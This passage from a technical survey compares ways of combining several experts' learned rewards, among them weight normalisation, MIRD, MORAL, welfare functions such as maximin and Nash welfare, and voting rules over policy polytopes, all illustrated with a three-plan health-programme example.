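Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and they cannot be inferred from an expert's behaviour because it does not reveal the scale of her reward. If expert 3's reward is multiplied by $m$ and the weights stay equal, plan A's total stays at 2, B's becomes $m$ and C's becomes $1.2+0.5m$. Plan A has the highest total when $m$ is below 1.6, C when $m$ is between 1.6 and 2.4, and B when $m$ is above 2.4. This is why doubling expert 3's scores earlier favoured C and tripling them favoured B.

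A common repair is to rescale each expert's returns so that her worst available policy scores 0 and her best scores 1:

$$\tilde V_i(\pi)=\frac{V_i(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}V_i(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'}V_i(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}V_i(\pi')}$$

Any multiplier or added constant in the original reward cancels out. The three experts' scores already run from 0 to 1, so A ranks first whatever scale the fitting produced.

The formula also makes the value judgement that the difference between the worst and best plans matters equally to every expert. An expert who sees little difference between the plans gets as much influence as one who believes the wrong plan will kill people. This is easy to defend for a panel of officials of equal standing, much like giving each of them one vote, but harder if expert 3 speaks for patients who could die and the others are mildly concerned about efficiency.

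The range also depends on which policies are available. Suppose one proposed plan is to call patients at night, which would make many of them leave the programme and reach nobody at high risk. The plan has zero coverage and a negative health gain, so no expert would choose it. But including it widens the range for experts 1 and 2, which brings their scores for the serious plans closer together.

| Health gain of the night-call plan | Total, A | Total, B | Total, C | Winner |
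|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan not proposed | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | A |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | C |
| −2 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.23 | B |

Adding the bad plan has the same effect as doubling or tripling expert 3's weight, so whoever draws up the list of options can change the weights without mentioning them. In a large decision problem the list contains every possible policy, and the worst one may be something no official would propose. Finding the best and worst policies also means solving the planning problem twice for each expert. The programme could instead measure the range over plans that meet a minimum standard, but it would have to agree on the standard before anyone knew which plan that standard favoured.

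The Lake Como method uses another convention, requiring the feature weights to add up to 1. This leaves the weights dependent on the units of the features. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. If the analyst measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double, the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, and the same weights would send the driver through the city.

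### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid committing to one set of weights. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A reward learned from her words will conflict with one learned from her actions, and at least one of them is wrong despite being inferred with confidence. Averaging the two would not show which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer an agent that stays uncertain, keeps its options open and gathers more information before doing anything irreversible.

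Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes two rewards and a model of the environment, and produces a distribution over rewards. To draw one reward from it, the method

1. picks a share $b$ at random from a beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, a share $b$ of them from a softmax policy for reward 1 and the rest from one for reward 2;
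3. fits a single maximum-entropy reward to the whole set.

Maximum-entropy fitting matches feature expectations, so the softmax policy for each drawn reward has feature expectations between those of the two original behaviours. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, whatever the true reward is, this policy earns at least as much of it as the worse of the two behaviours.

Summing the rewards gives no such guarantee. In one example, the rewards $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ lead to different states that both have the third feature, but maximising their sum leads to a state without it. If both experts valued that feature but the fitted rewards gave it no weight, using the sum loses something important that MIRD would have kept. For example, two nurses might both avoid calling at night even though "time of day" was not in the list of features.

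But the missing feature might be irrelevant and the new state a good compromise, as with plan C. With experts 1 and 3, $\beta=5$ and $b=1/2$, the simulated choices are A 44% of the time, B 46% and C 10%, and the reward that fits them has a weight of about −3.1 on both health gain and coverage. Under that reward, C ranks last of the three plans, and calling nobody ranks above all three. MIRD has the same fault as pooling because it pools simulated demonstrations.

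A variant, MIRD-IF, mixes the two rewards feature by feature before simulating. From $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ it also constructs $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Plan C is the best plan under $(1,1)$, so it now appears regularly in the simulated data. The number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the two rewards differ, so 20 such features would give about a million.

The tests used a simulated kitchen where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. None of these steps could be undone. The agent's planner penalized actions that would make any plausible reward harder to achieve later. One input reward gave 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake, so the sensible plan was to make dough and wait. When the two rewards were simply added, the agent always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward least often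 of the seven methods compared, although the agent sometimes did nothing with them because the fitted rewards were negative.

In another test, each input reward assigned 3 to its top-scoring dish and 1 to pasta. The agent using MIRD made dough, which ruled out pasta, whereas the agent using MIRD-IF kept the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider making dough right when the input rewards can be trusted, and waiting right when they may contain errors.

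MIRD largely removes the influence of scale because doubling a reward changes the resulting behaviour far less than it changes a sum of rewards. The designer sets the weights by choosing the beta distribution, and a symmetric one makes the two behaviours equally likely. Whoever answers the agent's later questions decides whatever the designer left open. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test this questioning stage, and the method as they describe it combines only two rewards.

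### Asking a judge for the weights

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) lets one person, the judge, set the weights by comparing pairs of trajectories. The method needs demonstrations labelled with the expert who gave them, and it first fits a separate neural-network reward to each expert's set. It then treats all non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1 as equally likely and narrows them down over repeated rounds. In each round, an agent trains on the sum of the experts' rewards, weighted by the average of the weights that are still plausible. The method then picks two of the agent's recent trajectories, asks the judge which is better, and updates the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the weighted sum of the experts' rewards as each trajectory's score. To ask fewer questions, it looks for pairs where either answer would rule out many weights.

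This corrects for scale. If expert 3's reward is twice as large as it should be, the judge's answers will eventually halve her weight. Very large rewards could still let a single answer rule out most of the candidate weights, so Peschl and colleagues divide each reward by the absolute return that the expert's own imitated policy earns under it. The division cancels a multiplier on the reward but not a constant added to it. If expert 3's scores were −1, 0 and −0.5 instead of 0, 1 and 0.5, her own plan would earn zero and the division would be impossible.

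Peschl and colleagues prove that for fixed weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, the trained policy minimises

$$\sum_i a_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_i(\tau)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories for expert $i$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The minimum is a geometric average of the experts' distributions, whereas pooled demonstrations amount to an arithmetic average. The difference matters for compromises. With experts 1 and 3, equal weights and $\beta=5$, the arithmetic average gives plan C a probability of 10%, and the geometric average gives it 39%. A geometric average penalises any plan that one of the experts would almost never choose, which counts against A and B but not against C.

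Two simulations tested the method. In the first, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid could earn reward by standing at a fire extinguisher or spend its time rescuing six people. It had the extinguisher reward and 50 demonstrations of rescuing. A simulated judge preferred whichever trajectory saved more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. The baseline was the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

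| Method | Comparisons | People saved, of 6 | Time steps at extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Single reward from comparisons | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL reached a reasonable trade-off after ten questions. It needed far fewer answers partly because it started with other information, an advantage Peschl and colleagues acknowledge.

The second simulation, on a 16-by-16 grid, had conflicting experts. One helped people and the other cleaned tiles, while both avoided breaking vases. The agent also had its own reward for delivering packages. The judge wanted the three activities in a particular ratio, and Peschl and colleagues tested ratios with every combination of 1, 2 and 3. In most runs the agent came very close to the desired ratio after 25 questions. In runs with 50 questions, the error rose sharply when they replaced 10% of the judge's answers with random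 ones, so a tired or careless judge could be a problem in practice.

They also trained an agent on the two experts' rewards with a judge who always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell. The judge can only choose among non-negative combinations of the experts' rewards, so she cannot reverse anything they agree on. This protects against a malicious judge, but it would also prevent a good judge from correcting a bad habit that all the experts share.

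Which of the three plans wins depends entirely on the judge. If expert 1 is the judge, the weight moves to health gain and A wins. If expert 3 is the judge, B wins. If the judge prefers C to both A and B, expert 3's weight will be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the combined weight of the other two. MORAL therefore works well once a panel has decided whose aims should count, but a panel that cannot agree on a plan may not agree on a judge either.

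Fitting a reward to every expert also splits the data, and Peschl and colleagues concede that it may be impractical for large collections of real demonstrations. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) studies a middle course between splitting the data and merging it, for experts whose policies are all Pareto optimal but reflect different aims. It proves that such policies are connected by changes to the action in one state at a time, and its algorithm uses what the policies have in common to learn from fewer demonstrations. The algorithm is guaranteed to learn a Pareto optimal policy, but plans A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, so the guarantee would not help to choose between them.

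### Shared values and individual weights

Experts may agree on what each objective means but disagree about how much it matters. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a method called Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ). It infers a vector of rewards for each expert, with one component per objective, and penalises differences between the experts' vectors. The penalty doesn't apply to the experts' priorities, so Experts 1 and 3 would end up with the same measures of health gain and coverage but still weight them differently.

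With shared objectives, the system can also act on priorities that no demonstrator had. Training requires labels for each demonstrator's priorities, and a second network predicts any missing labels from the trajectories. Yang and colleagues report performance close to the experts' own with full labels and competitive results with few or noisy ones. The penalty that pulls the experts' rewards together is a risk if they mean different things by an objective, because it then produces a measure that none of them uses.

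Whoever sets the final priorities chooses the weights, and in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) that person is the user. The method starts with datasets from two experts, for example one who favours speed and one who favours saving energy. It builds a series of compromise policies and condenses them into a single model, in which the user can adjust the balance between the two preferences. This suits a driver choosing how her own car behaves, but a health programme has one call list, so one person's setting would apply to everyone on it.

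In their work on value systems, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the objectives and the weights in separate stages. In the first stage, people compare pairs of trajectories for each value and state how much better one expresses it, for instance by rating both on a fixed scale. These grades give more information than a plain choice between the two. The researchers prove that, with accurate grades, enough linked comparisons and a perfect fit, the learned reward gives the compared trajectories their true scores up to an added constant, with no unknown multiplier. The second stage keeps these rewards fixed and uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights that best explain each person's behaviour.

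They tested this on simulated firefighters who balance professionalism against proximity (a readiness to save lives even at great personal risk). In a problem with 1,200 states, the method recovered the weights of six firefighters to within 0.002. It used each firefighter's exact policy rather than a limited set of demonstrations, which made the task easier.

Route choice on a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments was less straightforward. One simulated driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still model the driver very well on these roads, since they led to the same routes and predicted 95% of her preferences between random pairs of routes. But fast roads there also use less fuel, so it is impossible to tell from her choices whether she cares about speed or fuel. The error would matter if a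 city added up its drivers' weights to decide between a faster road and a cleaner one, because this driver would be counted as favoring sustainability when she is indifferent to it.

A related paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes a society by one shared meaning for each value, several sets of priorities, and a function that assigns each person to one of those sets. This is clustering again, but it groups people by their priorities after fixing what the values mean. Someone must still decide how much each group counts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning this too, with a function that combines the individuals' value systems, which they say "would require a cardinal representation" of each one. Graded comparisons could supply the strengths of preference this needs, but people use rating scales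 differently, and a person who gives every trajectory a 1 or a 10 would have more influence than one who keeps to the middle.

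## Welfare functions that protect the least satisfied expert

With equal weights, the sum of the experts' returns selects plan A, under which expert 3 gets nothing. Other weights would select C or B, but in any weighted sum a large enough gain for one expert makes up for any loss to another. A welfare function is any formula that combines the experts' returns into one number to maximise, and the sum is the simplest. Several others increase more when a low return rises than when a high return rises by the same amount, so they penalise plans that leave an expert with nothing.

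### From the sum to the minimum

The maximin rule, also called egalitarian, counts only the least satisfied expert:

$$W_{\min}(\pi)=\min_i V_i(\pi)$$

Two policies can tie under this rule even when one Pareto dominates the other. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Nash welfare, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the returns, none of which may be negative:

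$$W_{\text{Nash}}(\pi)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}V_i(\pi)$$

The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $V_{(1)}\le\dots\le V_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones more weight:

$$W_{\text{Gini}}(\pi)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,V_{(k)}(\pi),\qquad w_1\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

These weights are assigned to positions in the order, so nobody has to decide in advance which expert deserves more weight. Equal weights give the average return, which ranks policies the same way as the sum, and $w_1=1$ gives maximin.

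The α-fair family, which Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, set out alongside the Gini function, covers the same range with a single parameter:

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_i\frac{V_i(\pi)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha\neq 1\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i\log V_i(\pi) & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the plain sum. At $\alpha=1$ it is the logarithm of Nash welfare, so it ranks policies the same way Nash welfare does. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. According to *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024), only this family satisfies a set of six conditions on welfare functions. One condition is that experts who are indifferent between two policies must not affect how the two are ranked. The Gini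 function fails this condition because an indifferent expert can still change another expert's position in the order. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also bases its aggregation of rewards on six axioms.

### Why evenness counts, and why lotteries help

Suppose one expert scores 0.8 and another 0.2, and a new policy moves 0.1 from the first to the second. The sum stays at 1, but the Nash product rises from 0.16 to 0.21. A Gini function with weight 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher rises from 0.38 to 0.42. In the α-fair family, a small increase in an expert's return $V$ raises welfare by $V^{-\alpha}$ per unit, so for any positive $\alpha$ the same increase adds more welfare when it goes to the expert who has less. Economists call this preference for narrowing a gap the Pigou–Dalton principle, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal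 Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) includes it in its definition of fairness.

The same property can make a lottery better than any of the plans in it. Plans A and B each have a minimum of 0 and a Nash product of 0, but a coin toss between them gives every expert 0.5 on average. Maximin and Nash welfare therefore rank the toss above either plan, which is consistent with Diamond's defense of such tosses against Harsanyi.

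In the three-plan example, expert 3 is still slightly behind under plan C, with 0.5 against 0.6. Maximin therefore moves some probability from C to B until the scores are level. With probability $b$ on B, this happens when

$$0.6(1-b)=0.5+0.5b$$

so the programme adopts B with probability 1/11 and C with probability 10/11, and every expert scores 6/11, or about 0.55. Nash welfare mixes A with C instead. With probability $a$ on A, the product is $(0.6+0.4a)^2\times 0.5(1-a)$, which is largest at $a=1/6$. The result is one of the lotteries that dominated the pooled policy. Other values of $\alpha$ give the following results:

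| $\alpha$ | Best policy | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | A | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40% A, 60% C | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 1 (Nash) | 1/6 A, 5/6 C | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3 | C | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5% B, 95% C | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| No limit (maximin) | 1/11 B, 10/11 C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

As $w_1$ increases, the Gini function's choice jumps from A to C at 4/9 and from C to the maximin lottery at 6/11.

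Siddique and colleagues note that the Gini function equals the lowest weighted sum obtainable by reassigning its weights among the experts. They use this to show that some policy that is best under the Gini function also maximises an ordinary weighted sum. In the example, however, the maximin lottery maximises a weighted sum only in a tie with other policies. If expert 3's weight is exactly 1.2 times the combined weight of the other two, B, C and every mixture of them have the same total, so maximising that total does not determine the maximin lottery's probability of 1/11. At 0.8 times, A and C tie in the same way, and the total does not distinguish the Nash lottery from other mixtures of the two.

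A lottery evens out only the experts' expected satisfaction. If the Nash lottery selects A, expert 3 still gets nothing. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a paper on when an AI tool should ask its user for clarification, therefore computes welfare for each realised outcome and averages afterwards. A draw of A or B then contributes zero to both the minimum and the product, so both rules choose plan C with certainty. They also choose C if the programme is not allowed to randomise.

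Taking turns can also even out rewards, but the system has to keep track of past rewards. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, two parties have so far received 10 and 0, and the next action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the smaller amount and 0.2 for the larger. If the system counts only future rewards, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2, so it chooses (5, 5). If it also counts past rewards, adding (0, 10) gives totals of (10, 10), which score 10, while adding (5, 5) gives (15, 5), which scores 7, so it chooses (0, 10).

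### Units and zero points

If expert 3's reward doubles, the maximin solution moves to 2/7 A and 5/7 C. All three experts then score 5/7, but expert 3's score is in the doubled units, and her actual coverage has fallen from 0.55 to 0.36. Under maximin, unlike in a weighted sum, a larger reward reduces an expert's influence because it makes her look more satisfied. The bias from assuming $\beta=1$ for everyone therefore reverses and favors careless experts.

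Nash welfare doesn't move, because doubling one expert's returns doubles the product for every policy. Zhong and colleagues note that it is the only member of the α-fair family that ignores each expert's units, and that the sum is the only one that ignores where each expert's zero lies. Comparisons can't supply the zero that Nash welfare needs, so someone has to choose it. The bargaining version makes the choice explicit:

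$$\max_\pi\;\prod_i\big(V_i(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad V_i(\pi)>d_i \text{ for every } i$$

where $d_i$ is the lowest return that expert $i$ need accept. Changing only expert 3's zero point, on her original scale, gives:

| Expert 3's zero point | Nash policy | Health gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5/6 A, 1/6 C | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1/6 A, 5/6 C | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | C | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1/5 B, 4/5 C | 0.48 | 0.60 |

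The top row is the result the programme would get if it left the zero at 0 and used the "doubled, plus 1" version of expert 3's scores.

In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues set each party's zero at its worst available action. Under some further assumptions, each of the $M$ parties is then guaranteed at least $1/M$ of its largest possible gain. But the result again depends on which options are listed. If someone proposes the plan to call patients at night, with a health gain of −1, the Nash policy becomes 2/9 B and 7/9 C, and coverage rises from 0.42 to 0.61.

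Zhong and colleagues also allow the zero to be the return under a reference policy, such as the programme's current call list. This choice is less sensitive to bad proposals, but it favours experts who already do well under current practice, because an expert with a high zero gets more, as the table shows.

### Learning several parties' rewards from comparisons

Zhong and colleagues study how much data these rules need when the system must first learn the rewards. Each of $M$ parties makes $n$ comparisons, which follow the Bradley–Terry model. The theory makes four assumptions:

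- every reward is linear in $d$ known features, with bounded weights;
- all the weight vectors lie in one unknown space of $r$ dimensions, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$;
- the compared options differ in every direction of the feature space;
- the parties are diverse enough that together they cover all $r$ dimensions.

The method fits all the rewards jointly and constructs a confidence region around each. It then scores each policy by its lowest welfare under any rewards in those regions, and picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimism makes it less likely to choose actions that there is little data on.

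In the current version of the paper, retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the chosen policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant multiple of

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coefficient $C^*$ is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy poorly. The rate is the same for the sum, Nash welfare and maximin, so the choice among them needn't depend on which is easiest to learn.

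Learning one party's reward alone gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=100$ features, three shared dimensions and 1,000 parties, the first two terms in the bracket come to about 13, which is well below $d$. With ten parties, they come to more than 400. Ignoring constants, the guarantee therefore shows a benefit from joint learning only when there are many parties, and it shows none for a panel of three experts.

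Keeping the parties separate means that each must supply its own $n$ comparisons, and if the numbers differ, the guarantee depends on the smallest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as a budgeting problem and uses a welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect next. When the zero is a party's worst action, the comparisons must also cover that action well, which the plain sum doesn't require. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$, so their own bound may be loose by a factor of about $\sqrt r$.

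The revision also removed an extra factor of $M$ from the original bound, although the factor remains in the guarantee of approximate Pareto efficiency. The original applied the welfare function separately in each state, whereas the current version first averages each party's reward over states. This matters if parties could take turns. For example, if the programme faces two equally common situations and uses plan A in one and plan B in the other, the minimum is 0 in each, but every expert averages 0.5. The guarantees still cover only deterministic policies, so in a single-state problem like the three-plan example, they would not cover the lotteries that score higher under maximin and Nash welfare.

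### Changing the welfare function without retraining

Zhong and colleagues' method has to train a new policy whenever the welfare function changes. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid this by turning the problem into a series of weighted sums. They pick a target level of welfare and find the list of returns that reaches it and is nearest to the current returns. The direction from the current returns to that list gives the weights, which are largest where the shortfall is largest. The system then finds the best policy for those weights and repeats the process.

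Each step takes little compute for language models. Developers usually train these models with a penalty for departing from a reference model, and under that penalty the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted geometric average of the policies already trained for the separate rewards. Xiong and Singh fix the zero points by assuming that every reward has the same average under a known base policy, which is convenient but treats the base policy as equally good for everyone.

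Maximin has a simpler training procedure. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts people into groups with similar preferences and fits a reward to each group. Each training step finds the group that the current policy serves worst and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. The paper also proves a lower bound on what a group loses when the system learns one reward for everybody. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

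### Can one extreme expert decide?

Siddique and colleagues object that maximin is often inefficient because it depends only on the lowest return. Suppose the panel consists of expert 3 and 99 experts who agree with expert 1. Maximin still chooses 1/11 B and 10/11 C. Each of the 99 loses 0.055 relative to plan C so that expert 3 can gain 0.045.

The problem is worse when one expert gives every plan a low score. If the original panel gains an expert 4 who scores B at 0.1 and the other plans at 0, maximin chooses B with probability 10/11 and A with probability 1/11. The expected scores of experts 1 and 2 fall from 0.55 to 0.09, and expert 4's rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

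One reply is that maximin protects whoever is worst off, not a particular person. Expert 3 is far from getting her way in the original example, since the rule stops favouring her once she is no longer the worst off. This reply is persuasive if the scores are comparable, but Expert 4's low scores might mean only that she answered carelessly. If the programme rescales everyone's scores to a range of 0 to 1, maximin chooses a coin toss between A and B, which gives each expert half of what she could have had. Nash welfare chooses the same toss without rescaling.

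Nash welfare also depends on how many experts are on each side. With 99 experts on one side, it chooses A 97.5% of the time, and expert 3 gets coverage of only 0.0125. Whether that is fair depends on whether she represents only herself or a large group of patients.

Chakraborty and colleagues apply maximin to groups, so a single outlier has no veto unless the clustering gives her a group of her own. If she is placed in the nearest group instead, her interests are lost among those of its other members. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a softer standard, measuring egalitarian welfare by the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users. For the panel of 100, that average is highest under plan A, because the 29 fully satisfied experts in that 30% outweigh the one who gets nothing.

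A floor, or minimum score for every expert, protects the extreme expert while limiting her power. The programme could maximise the sum of scores among policies that give every expert at least 0.4. In the original example, this gives 1/5 A and 4/5 C, with scores of 0.68 for experts 1 and 2 and 0.4 for expert 3. If expert 4 joined, no policy could meet the floor, because her highest possible score is 0.1. The panel would have to decide whether her scores are on the same scale as everyone else's before it could use the rule.

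## Voting over policies

Maximin depends on how the experts' units compare, and Nash welfare depends on where each expert's zero lies. Voting rules depend on neither, because they use only the order in which each expert ranks the options. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting rules to policies. Having each expert rank a full list of policies is impractical, because a problem with 20 states and three actions already has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and infinitely many policies if randomisation is allowed. The paper therefore treats policies as points in a geometric shape and measures sets of policies by volume instead of counting policies one by one.

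### The occupancy polytope

The occupancy of a policy is the share of discounted time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

These shares are never negative, and they must agree with the transition probabilities. If $d_0(s)$ is the chance of starting in state $s$, then for every state

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

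so the time spent in a state equals the time that flows into it. All these conditions are linear. The points that satisfy them form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Each policy gives a point in this polytope, and each point gives back a policy, which chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$.

An expert's return is linear in the occupancy:

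$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R_i(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)$$

This is her discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Policies she likes equally lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and the slices for higher returns are parallel to it.

The three-plan example has one state and three actions, so its polytope is a triangle with plans A, B and C at the corners. Every other point is a lottery over the three plans. If the programme adopts the plans with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, expert 1's return is $a+0.6c$ and expert 3's is $b+0.5c$.

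### Ranks as volumes

An expert's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope that she likes no better than that policy:

$$F_i\big(J_i(\pi)\big)=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\{x\in\mathcal O:\ R_i\cdot x\le J_i(\pi)\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal O)}$$

Equivalently, a policy's rank is the probability that the expert likes it at least as much as a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope $\mathcal O$. Her favourite policy has rank 1.

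Replacing $R_i$ with $mR_i+k$, where $m$ is positive, does not change the rank. Because occupancies add up to 1, every return changes from $J$ to $mJ+k$. The condition in the formula becomes $mR_i\cdot x+k\le mJ_i(\pi)+k$, which selects the same points as before. Shaping and a wrong guess about an expert's $\beta$ also change her returns only in this way, so they do not affect the rank either. Carelessness therefore does not change an expert's influence, whereas it increases her influence under maximin and reduces it in a weighted sum.

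Ranking policies requires knowing how an expert views policies she would never follow, and the programme can learn this only from noisy choices or comparisons. Alamdari and colleagues assume that IRL has recovered each expert's reward accurately, up to scale and an additive constant.

In a triangle, the ranks have a simple formula. If an expert's best plan scores 1, her worst 0 and the remaining one $m$, then

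$$F(v)=\begin{cases}v^2/m & v\le m\\ 1-(1-v)^2/(1-m) & v\ge m\end{cases}$$

Plan C therefore has rank 0.6 for experts 1 and 2, and 0.5 for expert 3. These ranks happen to equal its scores, but a lottery's rank usually differs from its score.

### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a given percentage of voters should be able to veto the same percentage of the options. For policies, a coalition of $k$ out of $n$ experts blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some region to that policy, and the region fills at least a fraction $1-k/n+\varepsilon$ of the polytope. The proportional veto core contains the policies that no coalition blocks. The small allowance $\varepsilon$ is included because the core can be empty without it when there are infinitely many options, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues,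 2026) shows.

Alamdari and colleagues use a method from federated learning (training one model on many parties' data) to find a policy in the core. Each expert in turn removes the policies she likes least from those that remain, until she has removed slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. A binary search finds the cutoff. After the last turn, the method selects the remaining policy with the highest total return.

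No coalition of $k$ of the $n$ experts can block the surviving policy. The coalition's members removed only policies that they like no better than the survivor, so they removed none of the policies that they all prefer to it. Their removals cover nearly $k/n$ of the volume, and the remaining volume is too small to contain a blocking region.

With a negligible $\varepsilon$, the core of the three-plan example contains the lotteries between A and C that give A a probability between 8.7% and 18.4%. Experts 1 and 2 can block C because they both prefer 40% of all policies to it, and a coalition of two-thirds of the panel needs to prefer only a third. Expert 3 can block A because she prefers almost every policy to it. A's probability is 8.7%, the end of the range that suits her best, if she makes her cut last, and 18.4% if she makes it first. The Nash lottery, which gives A a probability of one-sixth,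 is in the core.

The core depends on the number of experts on each side. If expert 3 faces 99 experts who agree with expert 1, the core contains lotteries that give A a probability of 84 to 86%. Coverage is then 0.07 to 0.08, which is small but more than the 0.0125 that Nash welfare gave her.

### Quantile fairness

A policy is $q$-quantile fair if its rank is at least $q$ for every expert. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every problem has a policy with

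$$q=\Big(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\Big)^{\ell-1}\ \ge\ \frac1e\approx 0.37$$

where $\ell$ is the number of pairs of state and action. The number of experts does not matter, nor does how much they disagree.

The policy that proves this is the centroid of the polytope, its centre of gravity. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in $k$ dimensions leaves at least $(k/(k+1))^k$ of the volume on each side. In a triangle, for example, a cut through the centroid parallel to one side separates a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, which has 4/9 of the area. For each expert, the policies that earn the same reward as the centroid lie on such a cut, so at least that fraction of policies are no better than the centroid by her reward. The polytope has at most $\ell-1$ dimensions because occupancies add up to 1. The fraction falls towards $1/e$ as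 the number of dimensions increases.

No larger guarantee is possible, as an example with one state, $\ell$ actions and $\ell$ experts shows. Expert $i$ dislikes action $i$ and is indifferent among the rest. Any policy gives some action a probability of at least $1/\ell$, and the expert who dislikes that action likes the policy no better than one that uses the action exactly $1/\ell$ of the time. The policies that use the action at least that often form a copy of the polytope shrunk by a factor of $(\ell-1)/\ell$, and this copy's share of the polytope's volume is the bound above. In the published proof, each expert instead likes one action. With three actions, the even mixture would then have rank 5/9 for everyone, above the bound of 4/9, so the example works only with the rewards reversed.

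The proof also depends on randomising, because the centroid is usually a mixture. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), which introduced quantile fairness, concerns items that cannot be split. It guarantees everyone a rank of $1/(2e)$, or about 18%, provided that a version of the Erdős matching conjecture, a statement about families of sets, is true. In *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026) raise this to $1/e$ under the same assumption. They also prove a result that doesn't need the conjecture, by comparing each person's bundle with a poorer random one, in which each item reaches that person with probability $c/n$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people. Their proof works for any $n$ when $c=1/250$, but this is a very modest standard.

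The centroid ignores the experts' preferences. In the three-plan example, it adopts each plan a third of the time and has rank 0.47 for experts 1 and 2 and 0.5 for expert 3, so plan C dominates it. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the largest $q$ for which one policy can reach rank $q$ for every expert, a rule they call max-quantile. For a trial value of $q$, they compute the return $F_i^{-1}(q)$ that a policy needs to reach that rank for each expert $i$, and use a linear programme to check whether any policy meets all these minimums. If one does, they raise $q$, and otherwise they lower it. Among the policies that meet the final minimums, they choose one with the highest total return, which rules out any dominated policy.

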